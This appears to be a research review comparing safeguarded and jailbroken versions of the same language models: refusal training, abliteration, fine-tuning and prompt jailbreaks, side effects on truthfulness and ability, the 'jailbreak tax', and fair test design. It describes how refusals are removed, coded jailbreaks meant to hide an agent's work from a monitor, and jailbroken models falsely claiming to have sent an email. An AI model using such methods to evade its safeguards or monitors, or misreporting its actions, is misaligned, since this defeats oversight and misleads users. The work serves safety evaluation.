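# Comparing safeguarded and jailbroken versions of the same language model

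## Two versions of the same model and why they are compared

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, train them to refuse requests that could help someone do harm. To find out what this training achieves, researchers often test the same model twice, once as its developer releases it (the safeguarded version) and once after someone has made it stop refusing (a jailbroken version). The difference between the two results is an estimate of what the safeguards do, and people use these estimates to argue about whether a model is safe to release.

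In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3 8B Instruct, a chat model from Meta, to write a defamatory article about a US president. It declined and offered to help with something else. When they suppressed one signal inside the model and repeated the exact request, it wrote the article. The model had learned nothing between the two requests, so it could already write such an article, but its training had kept it from doing so.

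This design is attractive because it aims to vary refusal while keeping the request and the model's knowledge fixed. In practice, it rarely isolates refusal so cleanly, because the several ways to make a model stop refusing change different things. People also draw quite different conclusions from the same pair of numbers.

### Where refusals come from

A language model first learns to predict text from a large body of writing, and in the process it picks up chemistry, programming, rhetoric and much else, regardless of how that knowledge might be used. It learns to refuse requests later, during the further training that turns it into an assistant. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI does this.

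Training begins with worked examples. To produce them, OpenAI gives a reasoning model a risky prompt and the written content policy, tells it to consult the policy, and records its reasoning and answer. A second model judges the answers and removes the unsafe ones. OpenAI then trains the new model on the prompt and the answer without the policy text, so that it learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. The model then goes through reinforcement learning, in which graders score the answers it generates and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

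Models such as OpenAI's o3 were trained either to comply fully or to refuse. Yuan and colleagues show a flaw in this approach by asking o3 for the same technical figures, about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, in two wordings. o3 answered the neutral wording in full and flatly refused the one that suggested slightly worse intent. It had learned to distinguish between kinds of prompt, so whether it gave out the same information depended on how the request was worded.

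For GPT-5, OpenAI changed how answers are rewarded in training. Graders give each answer a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, *r* = *h* × *s*. A seriously unsafe answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a curt refusal gets little because its helpfulness score is low. On a borderline request, the best-scoring answer is therefore often a partial one that gives general information but no operational detail, which OpenAI calls a safe-completion. A safeguarded version trained this way may give a partial answer where an older model would have refused, so a comparison that counts only refusals will miss part of the training's effect.

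All of this ends up in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. System-level safeguards sit outside the weights. They are the filters, monitoring and account controls around a hosted model, one that runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes an unusually clear case, because the two products have the same weights. Anthropic offers Fable to the general public, with extra safeguards that block high-risk requests in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. It relaxes some of these in Mythos for vetted organisations. The card says at one point that Mythos "has no safeguards", but in the tests it reports, Mythos refused malicious coding and computer-use requests about as often as other recent Claude models, which suggests that Mythos has had safety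 training.

Anyone can download and change the weights of an open-weight model, but the download doesn't include the surrounding system. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) sort safeguards by whether they limit what a model can do, train its behaviour, control it from outside, or restrict who can use it. Developers of open-weight models have to rely on the first two, since they control neither the computer the model runs on nor who uses it.

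A model trained to refuse still has the knowledge it withholds, whereas filtering the training data can prevent a model from acquiring that knowledge at all. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out documents on biology that could serve both peaceful and hostile ends. Jailbreaking a filtered model would expose little in that field. Somebody would have to teach it the material, and O'Brien and colleagues found that their models resisted such retraining far longer than models with safeguards added after the main training. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Comparing safeguarded and jailbroken versions of a model therefore shows what the model withholds, but not how much protection comes from its never having learned something.

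### Ways to get a version that does not refuse

The least invasive way to remove a model's safeguards is to surround the harmful request with text that leads the model to answer it, leaving the weights unchanged. Anyone who can prompt the model can try this, even on a hosted model, although the host's filters may still catch the request or the answer. The effect lasts only while the added text is in the prompt. Because that text is part of the input, the safeguarded and jailbroken versions are, strictly speaking, answering different prompts.

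Further training on examples in which the assistant complies can jailbreak a model by altering its weights. Anyone with suitable hardware and some skill can do this to an open-weight model. With a closed model, an outsider needs the developer to offer fine-tuning (additional training on the customer's own examples) as a service. In *It's the Thought that Counts*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make a jailbroken version of GPT-4o without having its weights. Fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals in earlier work cited by Dombrowski and colleagues, so a firm that adapts an open-weight model could publish a partly jailbroken version without meaning to.

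Abliteration edits a model's weights directly to suppress the internal signal that produces refusals. It needs no retraining and no examples of harmful answers, but it does require access to the weights, so outsiders can only use it on open-weight models. Many people use abliterated models that someone else made. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that many are available on Hugging Face, a site where people share models.

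A helpful-only model is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse, so it has no refusal training to remove. With a closed model, only the developer can make one, because it takes the unreleased weights from before the safety training and the rest of the training recipe. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that even the developer may not already have one, because companies may teach helpfulness and refusal together. They then have to build a helpful-only model for the test. The paper's survey also found imprecise labels. Anthropic had reported results for a "low-refusal" model without saying how often it refused, and Meta had described tests "without guardrails" on models that still refused.

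The helpful-only model is probably the closest of these to the model that would have existed without safety training, but outsiders seldom get to test it. Bowen and colleagues found that independent evaluators mostly worked with the released version, though Anthropic now reports giving external testers versions with harmlessness training, without it, or both. Most published comparisons instead use a prompted, further trained or abliterated model, and each method of removing safeguards has its own side effects on the model's other abilities.

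### The single-direction account of refusal

Abliteration is based on the main finding of Arditi and colleagues. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers represents every word or word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with that many dimensions. The researchers recorded these points for a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is the direction from a typical harmless request to a typical harmful one.

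They then tested whether models need this direction in order to refuse by erasing it from the models' internal activity. Chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions now refused far fewer. They also added the direction during harmless requests to test whether it is enough on its own to cause refusal, and the models began to refuse those requests too. One declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga might be dangerous. Both results held across 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters.

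Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the internals of the leading proprietary models and do not know what the direction represents. It could as easily be "harm" or "danger" as refusal. The effect of their edit also varied more than the paper's title implies, depending on the text that came before the request. On one benchmark of harmful requests, the edit bypassed Llama-2 70B's refusals 62.9% of the time, but only 4.4% of the time with Meta's default system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) in place.

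Later researchers dispute how much of refusal one direction captures. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several other directions that control refusal but barely affect one another, which they take as evidence of multiple independent mechanisms. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, found separate signals for harmfulness and for refusal. On their account, a jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still registers the request as harmful.

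In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) studied everything a model declines, including requests that lack necessary information or ask for something the model cannot do. They computed a direction for each of 11 sets of prompts. Typical pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so the directions are clearly different. Yet pushing the model along any of them increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts in much the same way. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also reports that pushing a model along a direction for either lack-of-knowledge refusals or safety refusals shifts the reasons it gives. When Joad and colleagues erased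 the safety direction, safety refusals collapsed, but the models still declined roughly 30 to 50% of the prompts in the sets unrelated to safety.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) found a similar split in two small models. One direction was enough to control refusals that came from safety training, but even five could not control refusals of harmless questions when the model was instructed to refuse everything.

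Much of this disagreement concerns how a model represents refusal, and the practical result can hold even if the disagreement is real. Joad and Wang both broadly support Arditi's claim that one edit can switch off most safety refusals in the open-weight models studied so far. Young makes the related point that finding many directions does not show that anyone needs to remove many. An abliterated model may still decline some requests because it lacks information or ability, and those refusals should not count as safeguards that survived.

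### Three questions that one comparison seems to answer

Suppose a safeguarded version of a model complies with 5% of a set of harmful requests and its jailbroken version with 95%. These figures would be only partial evidence of what safety training changes in ordinary use, what the model could do if its safeguards failed, and how easily the safeguards fail.

How the two versions differ in ordinary use depends on what people ordinarily ask. Testing them on flagrantly harmful requests reveals little about how they handle ambiguous requests, or harmless ones that a model wrongly refuses. Removing a safeguard also doesn't exactly reverse the effect of adding it. A cleaner test would train two models identically except for the safety training, which in practice only the developer can do. Yuan and colleagues did something close to this at OpenAI. They kept the architecture, the data and the rest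 of the training recipe the same, changed the style of safety training, and graded the results on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. But they compared refusal training with safe-completion training, so their results don't show how either differs from no safety training.

The jailbroken or helpful-only version matters most for judging what a model could do if its safeguards failed. The safeguarded version is the baseline, and Dombrowski and colleagues call the difference in usable dangerous capability between the two the safety gap. Any such measurement is a lower bound because, as Bowen and colleagues note, nobody can be sure of having elicited everything a model can do, and a crude removal method may damage the model and lower the measured figure further. They also warn against looking at one version alone. A model that refuses every dangerous request may still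 have a dangerous capability, and one that complies readily may be too weak to do damage.

A compliance rate (the share of harmful requests that a model answers) does not show how easily the model's safeguards can be removed. A rate of 95% after removal shows that the removal succeeded, but not how much time, money, skill and access it took, or how many earlier attempts failed. A low rate after a failed attempt is just as hard to interpret, since another removal method might have worked.

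### Willingness, capability and effect

The word "dangerous" can also refer to a model's willingness (whether it tries to do what someone asks), its capability (how well it does when it tries) or its effect (what then changes in the world). Kowal and colleagues deliberately consider only willingness. They count a message as an attempt at persuasion if its apparent goal is to shape someone's beliefs or actions, "regardless of the attempt's success".

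Without this separation, a model that is unable to do harm can be mistaken for one that chooses not to. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight models that operate phones on a user's behalf. Claude Opus 4.6 and MobileAgent 3.5 scored almost the same on ordinary tasks (53.0% and 52.8%), but in risky situations where the model took a relevant action, Opus chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. The opposite mistake is to assume that a model that complies is also capable. Young cites a study in which suppressing the refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47, while the score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50.

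Effect is the hardest of the three to measure, because measuring it usually requires human participants. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range Anthropic associates with its second tier of harmful manipulation when tested on running an influence campaign. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) did test models on people, and one of its experiments shows that a model's willingness to comply, its ability to persuade and its effect on behaviour need not match. In that experiment, 1,272 American adults each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with one of four safeguarded models, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for the theory ("bunking") or against it ("debunking"). When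 told to argue for it, Grok 4 did so in 94% of conversations, and belief rose by about 21 points on a 100-point scale. GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%, and belief fell by 14 points. Lack of skill is unlikely to explain GPT-5.2's low rate, since it mostly argued against the theory and considerably reduced people's belief in it. But after talking to Grok 4, the share of participants who said they would publicly post in favour of the theory rose by only 8.5 percentage points, a change that chance could plausibly explain. Participants only stated how likely they would be to share mock posts, so the experiment did not measure what they would actually have done.

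## What else changes when safeguards are removed

Removing a model's safeguards can change more than its refusals, and the other changes depend on the method a researcher uses. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) used three methods to jailbreak each of two small open-weight chat models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The resulting versions complied with harmful requests about equally readily but differed widely in what they could still do.

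The researchers made a supervised version by training the model to imitate compliant answers to harmful requests. For a reinforcement-trained version, they supplied only the requests, and another language model scored the model's own answers, giving higher scores to worse violations of a safety policy. They also made an abliterated version. GPT-4o-mini then graded each version's answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful, and all the jailbroken versions scored close to 5.

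### Equal compliance, unequal ability

On standard benchmarks the versions came apart. The scores below are percentages, and higher is better.

| Model | Version | Commonsense (HellaSwag) | Following instructions (IFEval) | Coding (HumanEval) | School maths (GSM8K) | Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Safeguarded | 65.7 | 68.9 | 85.4 | 83.8 | 62.9 |
| | Reinforcement-trained | 71.7 | 66.8 | 84.1 | 83.7 | 60.0 |
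| | Abliterated | 65.3 | 69.5 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 60.2 |
| | Supervised | 57.4 | 24.9 | 71.3 | 74.6 | 45.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safeguarded | 71.7 | 60.3 | 68.3 | 76.9 | 55.0 |
| | Reinforcement-trained | 65.4 | 60.9 | 68.9 | 77.5 | 45.0 |
| | Abliterated | 72.0 | 60.9 | 66.5 | 77.0 | 50.8 |
| | Supervised | 49.5 | 23.6 | 0.0 | 2.4 | 41.4 |

The supervised Llama solved none of the coding problems and almost none of the school maths, while the safeguarded version solved 68% of the coding problems. A researcher who tested only the supervised version would conclude that Llama had no coding ability to misuse. The other two methods kept coding, maths and instruction-following scores within about two points of the original. However, reinforcement learning raised Qwen's commonsense score by six points and lowered Llama's by about as much.

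These results don't show that supervised training is always the destructive option, because a different training set-up might have done less damage. Kabir and Tiganj did not match the learning rates or the number of updates between the two kinds of training, and they report no repeat runs. They also had to choose when to stop the supervised training. Stopping early left the model noticeably less compliant than the reinforcement-trained version, while continuing made it lose more ability.

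The versions were equally compliant only on the two benchmarks that Kabir and Tiganj used for the grading. On a separate pool of harmful requests, the supervised Llama complied with 46%, the abliterated version with 78%, and the reinforcement-trained version with 81%. A third of the supervised version's compliant answers failed a content check, so it gave valid harmful answers to only 31% of requests, compared with 60% for the abliterated version and 66% for the reinforcement-trained one. Versions can therefore all receive nearly full marks for harmfulness from a grader and still differ twofold in how often they give usable answers.

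Abliteration's side effects look small in the table, but they vary with the tool and the model. Young (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods*, applied several publicly available tools to the same models. On Yi-1.5-9B, which originally solved 70.9% of a set of school maths problems, one tool raised the score by 1.5 points and another lowered it by 18.8. The standard error was about 1.3 points, so the larger change is unlikely to be due to the particular problems chosen. The tool that caused it lowered Mistral-7B's maths score by less than 0.2 points. Young ran each combination once, so it is unclear how much the results would differ if the same tool were applied again.

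### Truthfulness and judgement

A model can keep its general ability and still become less truthful. Staff at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court use language models on the court's own computers to draft translations and summaries. The models sometimes refuse to process criminal rulings because the rulings describe violence and sexual abuse in detail. In *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts*, Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this by abliterating Llama 3.3 70B. On 5,200 prompts built from 100 extracts of public rulings, refusals fell from 6.8% to zero. Automatic judges rated the translations at most 0.09 points worse on a five-point scale.

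Scores for general knowledge, commonsense and instruction-following stayed within one point of the original model's. But the score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions, fell 7.1 points from 71.5%. The abliterated versions of Llama and Qwen made by Kabir and Tiganj lost 4.2 and 2.7 points respectively on the same test, again with little change in most other abilities. Three models is a small sample, but TruthfulQA scores fell for all of them, and testing only general knowledge or maths would not have revealed this.

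The edit also had effects well outside court work. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the compliance rate rose from 14.5% to 55.5%. Wuhrmann and colleagues also tested another abliterated version of the same Llama model, which was already publicly available, and it complied with 82.5%. Results reported for "abliterated Llama 3.3 70B" could therefore come from either of two models whose compliance rates differ by 27 points. The court researchers had tuned their edit on refused court prompts and tried to change the model's other outputs as little as possible, which may be why their version still refused more requests. They measured truthfulness only on their own version, so the study doesn't show whether the more compliant one is also less truthful.

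According to an automatic judge, the safeguarded version deliberately left out or softened explicit details in 12.3% of its summaries, compared with 3.7% for the abliterated version. These figures are rough, because judges agreed only moderately on what counts as softening and all summaries have to omit things. A manual check did find the safeguarded version omitting crucial details of an offence that the abliterated version kept.

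It is unknown why abliteration would affect truthfulness, but one possible reason is that it makes a model more likely to agree with whatever it reads. Ko (2026), in *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, compared two models with their abliterated versions on pairs of opposing statements, mostly about the status of Taiwan. Abliterating NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt shifted the balance between the two sides by at most 0.06 on a scale from −1 to +1, but made the model more likely to say yes to both. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Joad and colleagues attribute the similar effects of their different refusal directions to a shared core of internal features. If they are right, an edit aimed at safety refusals could also weaken a model's resistance to affirming false statements, though no one has shown that this explains the lower truthfulness scores.

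Abliteration did shift the position of Ko's other model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It removed all the model's refusals to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown and moved its scores 0.21 to 0.34 towards the Taiwanese government's side. The model still affirmed that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China, however the question was worded. Opinions absorbed in training can thus remain after the refusals are gone, even though people often download abliterated models to escape political censorship. In a study of political persuasion, a jailbroken version may therefore argue one side more readily than the other for reasons unrelated to safety training.

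Side effects also appear in tasks where there is nothing to refuse. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, had two models and their abliterated versions predict whether Polish shares would rise or fall in the coming week. The original models made 10,800 predictions without refusing once. Given identical evidence, the abliterated versions predicted a rise more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Google's Gemma and 7.4 for Alibaba's Qwen. On a scale from 0 to 1, stated confidence rose by 0.109 in Qwen and fell by 0.008 in Gemma. No version predicted share movements well, so the edit had changed the models' tendencies without changing their skill. These results come from one task in one language, and both abliterated versions came from the same maker.

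Fafuła also reports two misleading results. An earlier pilot had suggested that abliteration removes a model's doubts, but the two versions had been compressed with different software, and the result did not hold up with uncompressed models. Later, a downloaded abliterated model came with an outdated formatting file that garbled its instructions, so Fafuła discarded that run. A difference between an original model and someone else's jailbroken copy may have nothing to do with the removal of refusals.

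### Recognising harm while complying

Kabir and Tiganj also asked each version to rate harmful requests instead of answering them. The ratings covered how clearly each request broke a safety policy, how strongly a safe assistant should refuse it, and how likely a helpful answer was to contain usable harmful guidance. The reinforcement-trained versions gave much the same ratings as the originals, even though they carried out such requests when asked directly. The supervised versions largely lost the ability to make these judgements. Abliteration left Llama's ratings almost intact and partly degraded Qwen's. A model that correctly labels a request as harmful may therefore have no working safeguards.

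Kabir and Tiganj tested whether a reminder could make jailbroken models refuse. They told each version to consider whether a request was unsafe before answering. The average harmfulness score of the reinforcement-trained Qwen fell from 5.0 to 1.0, the lowest possible, while that of the supervised Qwen fell only from 4.8 to 4.1. They conclude that reflection works on reinforcement-trained models because those models still recognise harm, and that it has little effect on supervised models.

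Their Qwen results support this conclusion, but their Llama results don't. The supervised Llama's score fell from 4.9 to 2.5, slightly further than the reinforcement-trained Llama's, which fell from 5.0 to 2.7. The scores also can't show why the supervised Llama improved. It may have refused more often, or its answers may have become too confused for the grader to find them harmful. The second explanation is plausible because the model had lost nearly all its ability at maths.

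A test that Kabir and Tiganj ran on the models' internal activity gives better support for a difference between the methods. They measured how strongly the refusal signal appeared in the original model and restored that strength in each jailbroken version. In both model families, this brought back refusals strongly in the abliterated versions, partly in the reinforcement-trained ones, and essentially not at all in the supervised ones. Abliteration seems to suppress a signal that the rest of the model can still use, whereas this supervised training changed much more. The test needs the original model as a reference, so it is weak evidence of how easily anyone could repair a jailbroken model in practice.

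Training a model to comply with every request can also teach it to go along with requests that are impossible to fulfill. When Kabir and Tiganj asked about things that do not exist, the safeguarded Llama accepted the false premise 16% of the time. The reinforcement-trained version did so 97% of the time and the supervised version 98%, while the abliterated version, at 12.5%, was no worse than the original. The safeguarded Qwen had a much higher rate of 61%, which rose to 99% in the reinforcement-trained version, 97% in the supervised version and 76% in the abliterated version. In one example, a request required Qwen to send an email, which it could not do. The safeguarded version said so, but the abliterated and supervised versions claimed to have sent it.

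After a short round of further training that rewarded the reinforcement-trained models for admitting what they could not do, the rate of false claims fell to 2% in Llama and 79% in Qwen. Compliance with harmful requests hardly changed in Qwen and fell by only five points in Llama. So a jailbroken model's false claims are largely separable from its willingness to do harm. Testers who trust a jailbroken model's claim that it has finished a task will overestimate what it can do.

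Asking a model whether someone has jailbroken it isn't much use either. Kabir and Tiganj asked the versions whether they were more likely than a typical assistant to comply with harmful requests. In the sample responses, most of the Qwen versions, including jailbroken ones, answered no, while most of the Llama versions, including the safeguarded one, answered yes. The answer depended more on the model family than on whether the safeguards were in place.

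Removing refusals can make some kinds of self-report more accurate. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested whether models could detect a concept inserted into their internal activity. Suppressing the refusal direction improved detection, after allowing for false alarms, in all five models tested. The largest gains ranged from about 15 to 58 percentage points, though one model gained almost nothing on average. Suppressing a random direction of the same size mostly brought no improvement. The two versions of a model could therefore describe themselves differently because of the edit, even when the question has nothing to do with harm.

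### The jailbreak tax

Jailbreaking a model with a prompt can also make its answers worse. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, proposed measuring this loss as a share of the model's normal performance:

**jailbreak tax = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) ÷ baseline accuracy**

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, normally answers 64.6% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. Under a range of jailbreaks, it averages 39.1%. Dividing the loss of 25.5 percentage points by the normal score of 64.6% gives a tax of about 39%. A tax of zero would mean that the jailbroken model performs as well as the normal one.

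The effect of jailbreaking on accuracy is hard to measure with harmful requests. Judging whether instructions for a weapon would work takes expertise, and there is no baseline because the safeguarded model refuses to answer unless someone jailbreaks it. Nikolić and colleagues avoided both problems by using harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to refuse school maths or multiple-choice biology questions. Then they jailbroke the models and compared their accuracy with that of the original models, which had never refused these subjects.

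All eight of the jailbreaks Nikolić and colleagues tried could get past the model's refusals on maths, but some made its answers much less accurate, and the worst reduced accuracy by 92%. The most damaging attacks generally used another language model to rewrite the prompt. Attacks that succeeded about equally often could differ enormously in how much they reduced accuracy. Overriding the instruction to refuse didn't reduce accuracy at all, which suggests that the refusals had not damaged the underlying ability. Fine-tuning also did little damage, unlike the supervised training in Kabir and Tiganj's study. The two results are compatible because Nikolić and colleagues had fine-tuned on correct answers in the subject they were testing.

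Refusals that researchers add for an experiment may not behave like a developer's own safeguards. Nikolić and colleagues therefore rewrote maths problems to be about topics like bombs and drug trafficking, which Claude 3.5 Haiku would refuse without any extra training. Because an odd setting could make a problem harder, they also rewrote the problems to feature unicorns and magic potions, and kept only those that Claude could solve in that form. Jailbreaks still reduced its accuracy by up to 26%.

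A year later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Anthropic, reported much smaller performance losses in stronger models. The researchers tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five benchmarks of scientific knowledge and reasoning. Most of the jailbreaks came from outside testers who had been attacking Anthropic's real safeguards. Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6, set to its maximum thinking effort, lost 7.7%. The strongest attack evaded Anthropic's deployed filters on 92 to 100% of harmful test prompts and reduced Opus 4.6's performance at that setting by only about 2%.

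Even the 7.7% comes mostly from one benchmark, CloningScenarios, which consists of long multi-step laboratory problems. Opus at maximum thinking dropped from 97.0% to 73.2% on it, a tax of about 25%, compared with an average of about 3.5% on the other four benchmarks. The baseline scores on CloningScenarios are all consistent with a test of just 33 questions. If the test is that small, 97.0% means one wrong answer, and a few lucky or unlucky questions could noticeably shift the average. CloningScenarios is also an exception to the trend, because Opus 4.5 lost only 17% on it, less than the stronger configuration.

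A percentage loss also doesn't show how well the model still performs. On GPQA Diamond, the jailbroken Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking scored 87.3%, compared with 74.2% for Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. Someone looking for help would do better with the jailbroken strong model than with the weaker model, even though the weaker model's performance wasn't reduced by a jailbreak. Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe.

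The 92% and the 7.7% aren't directly comparable, so they don't show that the problem has nearly disappeared. The 92% is the worst single result, the 7.7% is an average, and the two teams counted differently. Suppose a model normally gets 80 of 100 questions right, and a jailbreak gets it to answer only 50 of them, 40 correctly. Nikolić and colleagues would count only the 50 answered questions, find the usual 80% accuracy, and report a tax of zero. Zhu and colleagues would count 40 correct answers out of 100 and report a loss of half.

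Another of Zhu's choices lowers the figure. For each jailbreak, the team tried ten strategies for prompting the model to reason about the question and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would presumably do the same. They also used the best of the ten for the baseline. No single strategy was best more than about a fifth of the time, so anyone who tried only one would usually recover less of the model's ability. Nikolić and colleagues did no comparable search.

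The teams disagree about whether more capable models lose less performance when jailbroken. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama models from 8 to 405 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost about as much as the smaller ones. The choice of attacks probably explains some of the disagreement. Of Zhu's 28 jailbreaks, 19 put the request in some kind of code, which stronger models are better at decoding. Greater capability may help less when another model has rewritten the prompt badly. But decoding can't be the whole explanation, since the performance loss from Zhu's other jailbreaks also fell sharply between Haiku 4.5 and the next model up.

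### Reasoning, agents and harmless stand-ins

Jailbreaks seem to impair reasoning more than recall. Zhu and colleagues estimated how much reasoning each benchmark needs by comparing the models' scores when answering immediately with their best scores when reasoning first. Reasoning added about 25 points on GPQA Diamond but only 1 point on WMDP Bio, a test of biological knowledge. Across all the models, jailbreaks lowered scores by an average of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP Bio.

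This pattern is only suggestive, because it rests on five benchmarks that also differ in subject and length. Difficulty alone doesn't seem to produce it. When Nikolić and colleagues moved from school maths to increasingly hard competition problems, the jailbreak tax did not consistently rise, and two of the most damaging attacks lowered performance most on the school maths. Jailbreaks may do extra damage only when a task involves many steps that depend on earlier ones, but neither study tested that explanation directly.

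Jailbreaks may impair a model more on tasks that an AI agent carries out over many steps than on question-and-answer benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues gave 30 open-ended biology tasks to an agent that could use tools and delegate work to other agents. They used a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6, so refusals are unlikely to explain a loss of performance. Nine jailbreaks reduced its score by 40% on average, with individual losses ranging from 1.7% to 75.6%. On the question-and-answer benchmarks, the same model lost 8 to 15%.

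The researchers rightly call this result preliminary. In the coded jailbreaks, they wanted the agent to work entirely in code so that a monitor couldn't read its work, but the agent kept switching back to plain language. The most consistent jailbreak kept it in code for about three quarters of its turns, and the least consistent for about a quarter. A real monitor would probably have caught many of these runs. But an attacker who designed a jailbreak specifically for agents might lose much less than 40%. The strongest attack from the main experiment did badly here, apparently because its text displaced the agent's instructions, and an attacker could fix that problem.

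Both studies mainly use harmless questions to stand in for harmful ones, and Zhu and colleagues explicitly assume that the losses carry over. Harmless tests might underestimate the loss, because even after a jailbreak a model could answer harmful questions more vaguely or less completely than harmless ones, much as the safeguarded Llama sometimes softened its summaries of court rulings. Multiple-choice questions also provide a fixed set of answers, whereas someone seeking dangerous help would need the model to produce a full plan and would have to notice its mistakes. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that developers give researchers access to versions without safety training, so that they can measure the tax on harmful tasks whose results can be checked, such as those in cybersecurity.

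## Designing a fair comparison

Removing safeguards can also change a model's skills and other behavior, so safety training may not explain the whole difference between the two versions. Researchers have to keep other factors the same where they can, and use control conditions to estimate the effects of the factors they can't hold constant.

### What has to match

Both versions should come from the same checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights at one point in training. Hosted products make this harder to ensure. When a filter blocks a request to Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic can route the request to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, so a test of the product would then partly test a different model.

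Both versions also need the same system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in claude.ai's system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests. If only the safeguarded version gets such instructions, their effect will look like an effect of training.

Language models choose each word fragment, or token, partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) tested small Llama and Mistral models at temperatures of 0 and 0.7. On average, the Llama models complied with more harmful requests at the higher temperature, while Mistral showed no clear effect. Because the effect differs between models, a tester can't correct for mismatched temperatures with a standard adjustment.

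Setting the temperature to zero doesn't make answers fully repeatable. Computers round numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions affects the rounding. So the same model can answer differently depending on the hardware, the software and the other requests in its batch, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) explain in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. They cite earlier work in which the accuracy of reasoning models varied by up to 9% for such reasons.

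Both versions need the same limit on response length, but it can affect them differently. A refusal fits into a few hundred tokens, while a detailed answer may be cut off. Young allowed every version 512 tokens and recorded whether each compliant answer had finished or hit the limit. In tests of agents, both versions also need the same tools. Otherwise, a jailbroken version with web access might do better only because it can look things up.

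The date of testing matters because developers update hosted models and evaluators update their tests. Anthropic recently revised a test of practical virology knowledge. On the old version, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Claude Mythos 5 scored 0.56, but on the new one they scored 0.55 and 0.59, reversing their order. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, but a tester who took one score from an old report and measured the other today could mistake such a difference for an effect of safeguards. Scoring rules can matter even more. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) changed only the rule for extracting final answers from one model's text, and its score on school maths rose from 23.2% to 56.6%.

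### Why a helpful-only model is a sibling

A helpful-only model differs from the released model in more than its refusals, because the two share their early training and then develop separately. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic used in many of its biological and chemical tests was an earlier snapshot, so it lacked some of the released model's later training. It also occasionally refused or underperformed on dangerous biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

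The two versions may also differ in judgement. Expert testers found that Mythos 5.1 gave overly optimistic plans and dismissed practical obstacles until someone challenged it. Anthropic notes that such faults may be worse in the helpful-only version. A helpful-only model could therefore score higher than the released model because it refuses less, or lower because it has had less training, and a single score would combine the two effects.

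### Harmless tasks as a control

One way to separate refusal from other changes is to give both versions harmless tasks as well as harmful ones. The researcher then subtracts the change on the harmless tasks from the change on the harmful tasks, a method known as difference-in-differences:

**adjusted change = (jailbroken − safeguarded, harmful tasks) − (jailbroken − safeguarded, harmless tasks)**

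Suppose that jailbreaking a model raises its score on harmful tasks from 10 to 55 and lowers its score on harmless tasks from 80 to 70. The raw gain on harmful tasks is 45 points. Subtracting the change on harmless tasks gives an adjusted gain of 45 − (−10) = 55 points. The removal method seems to have damaged the model's general performance, which hid part of the safeguards' effect on the harmful-task score.

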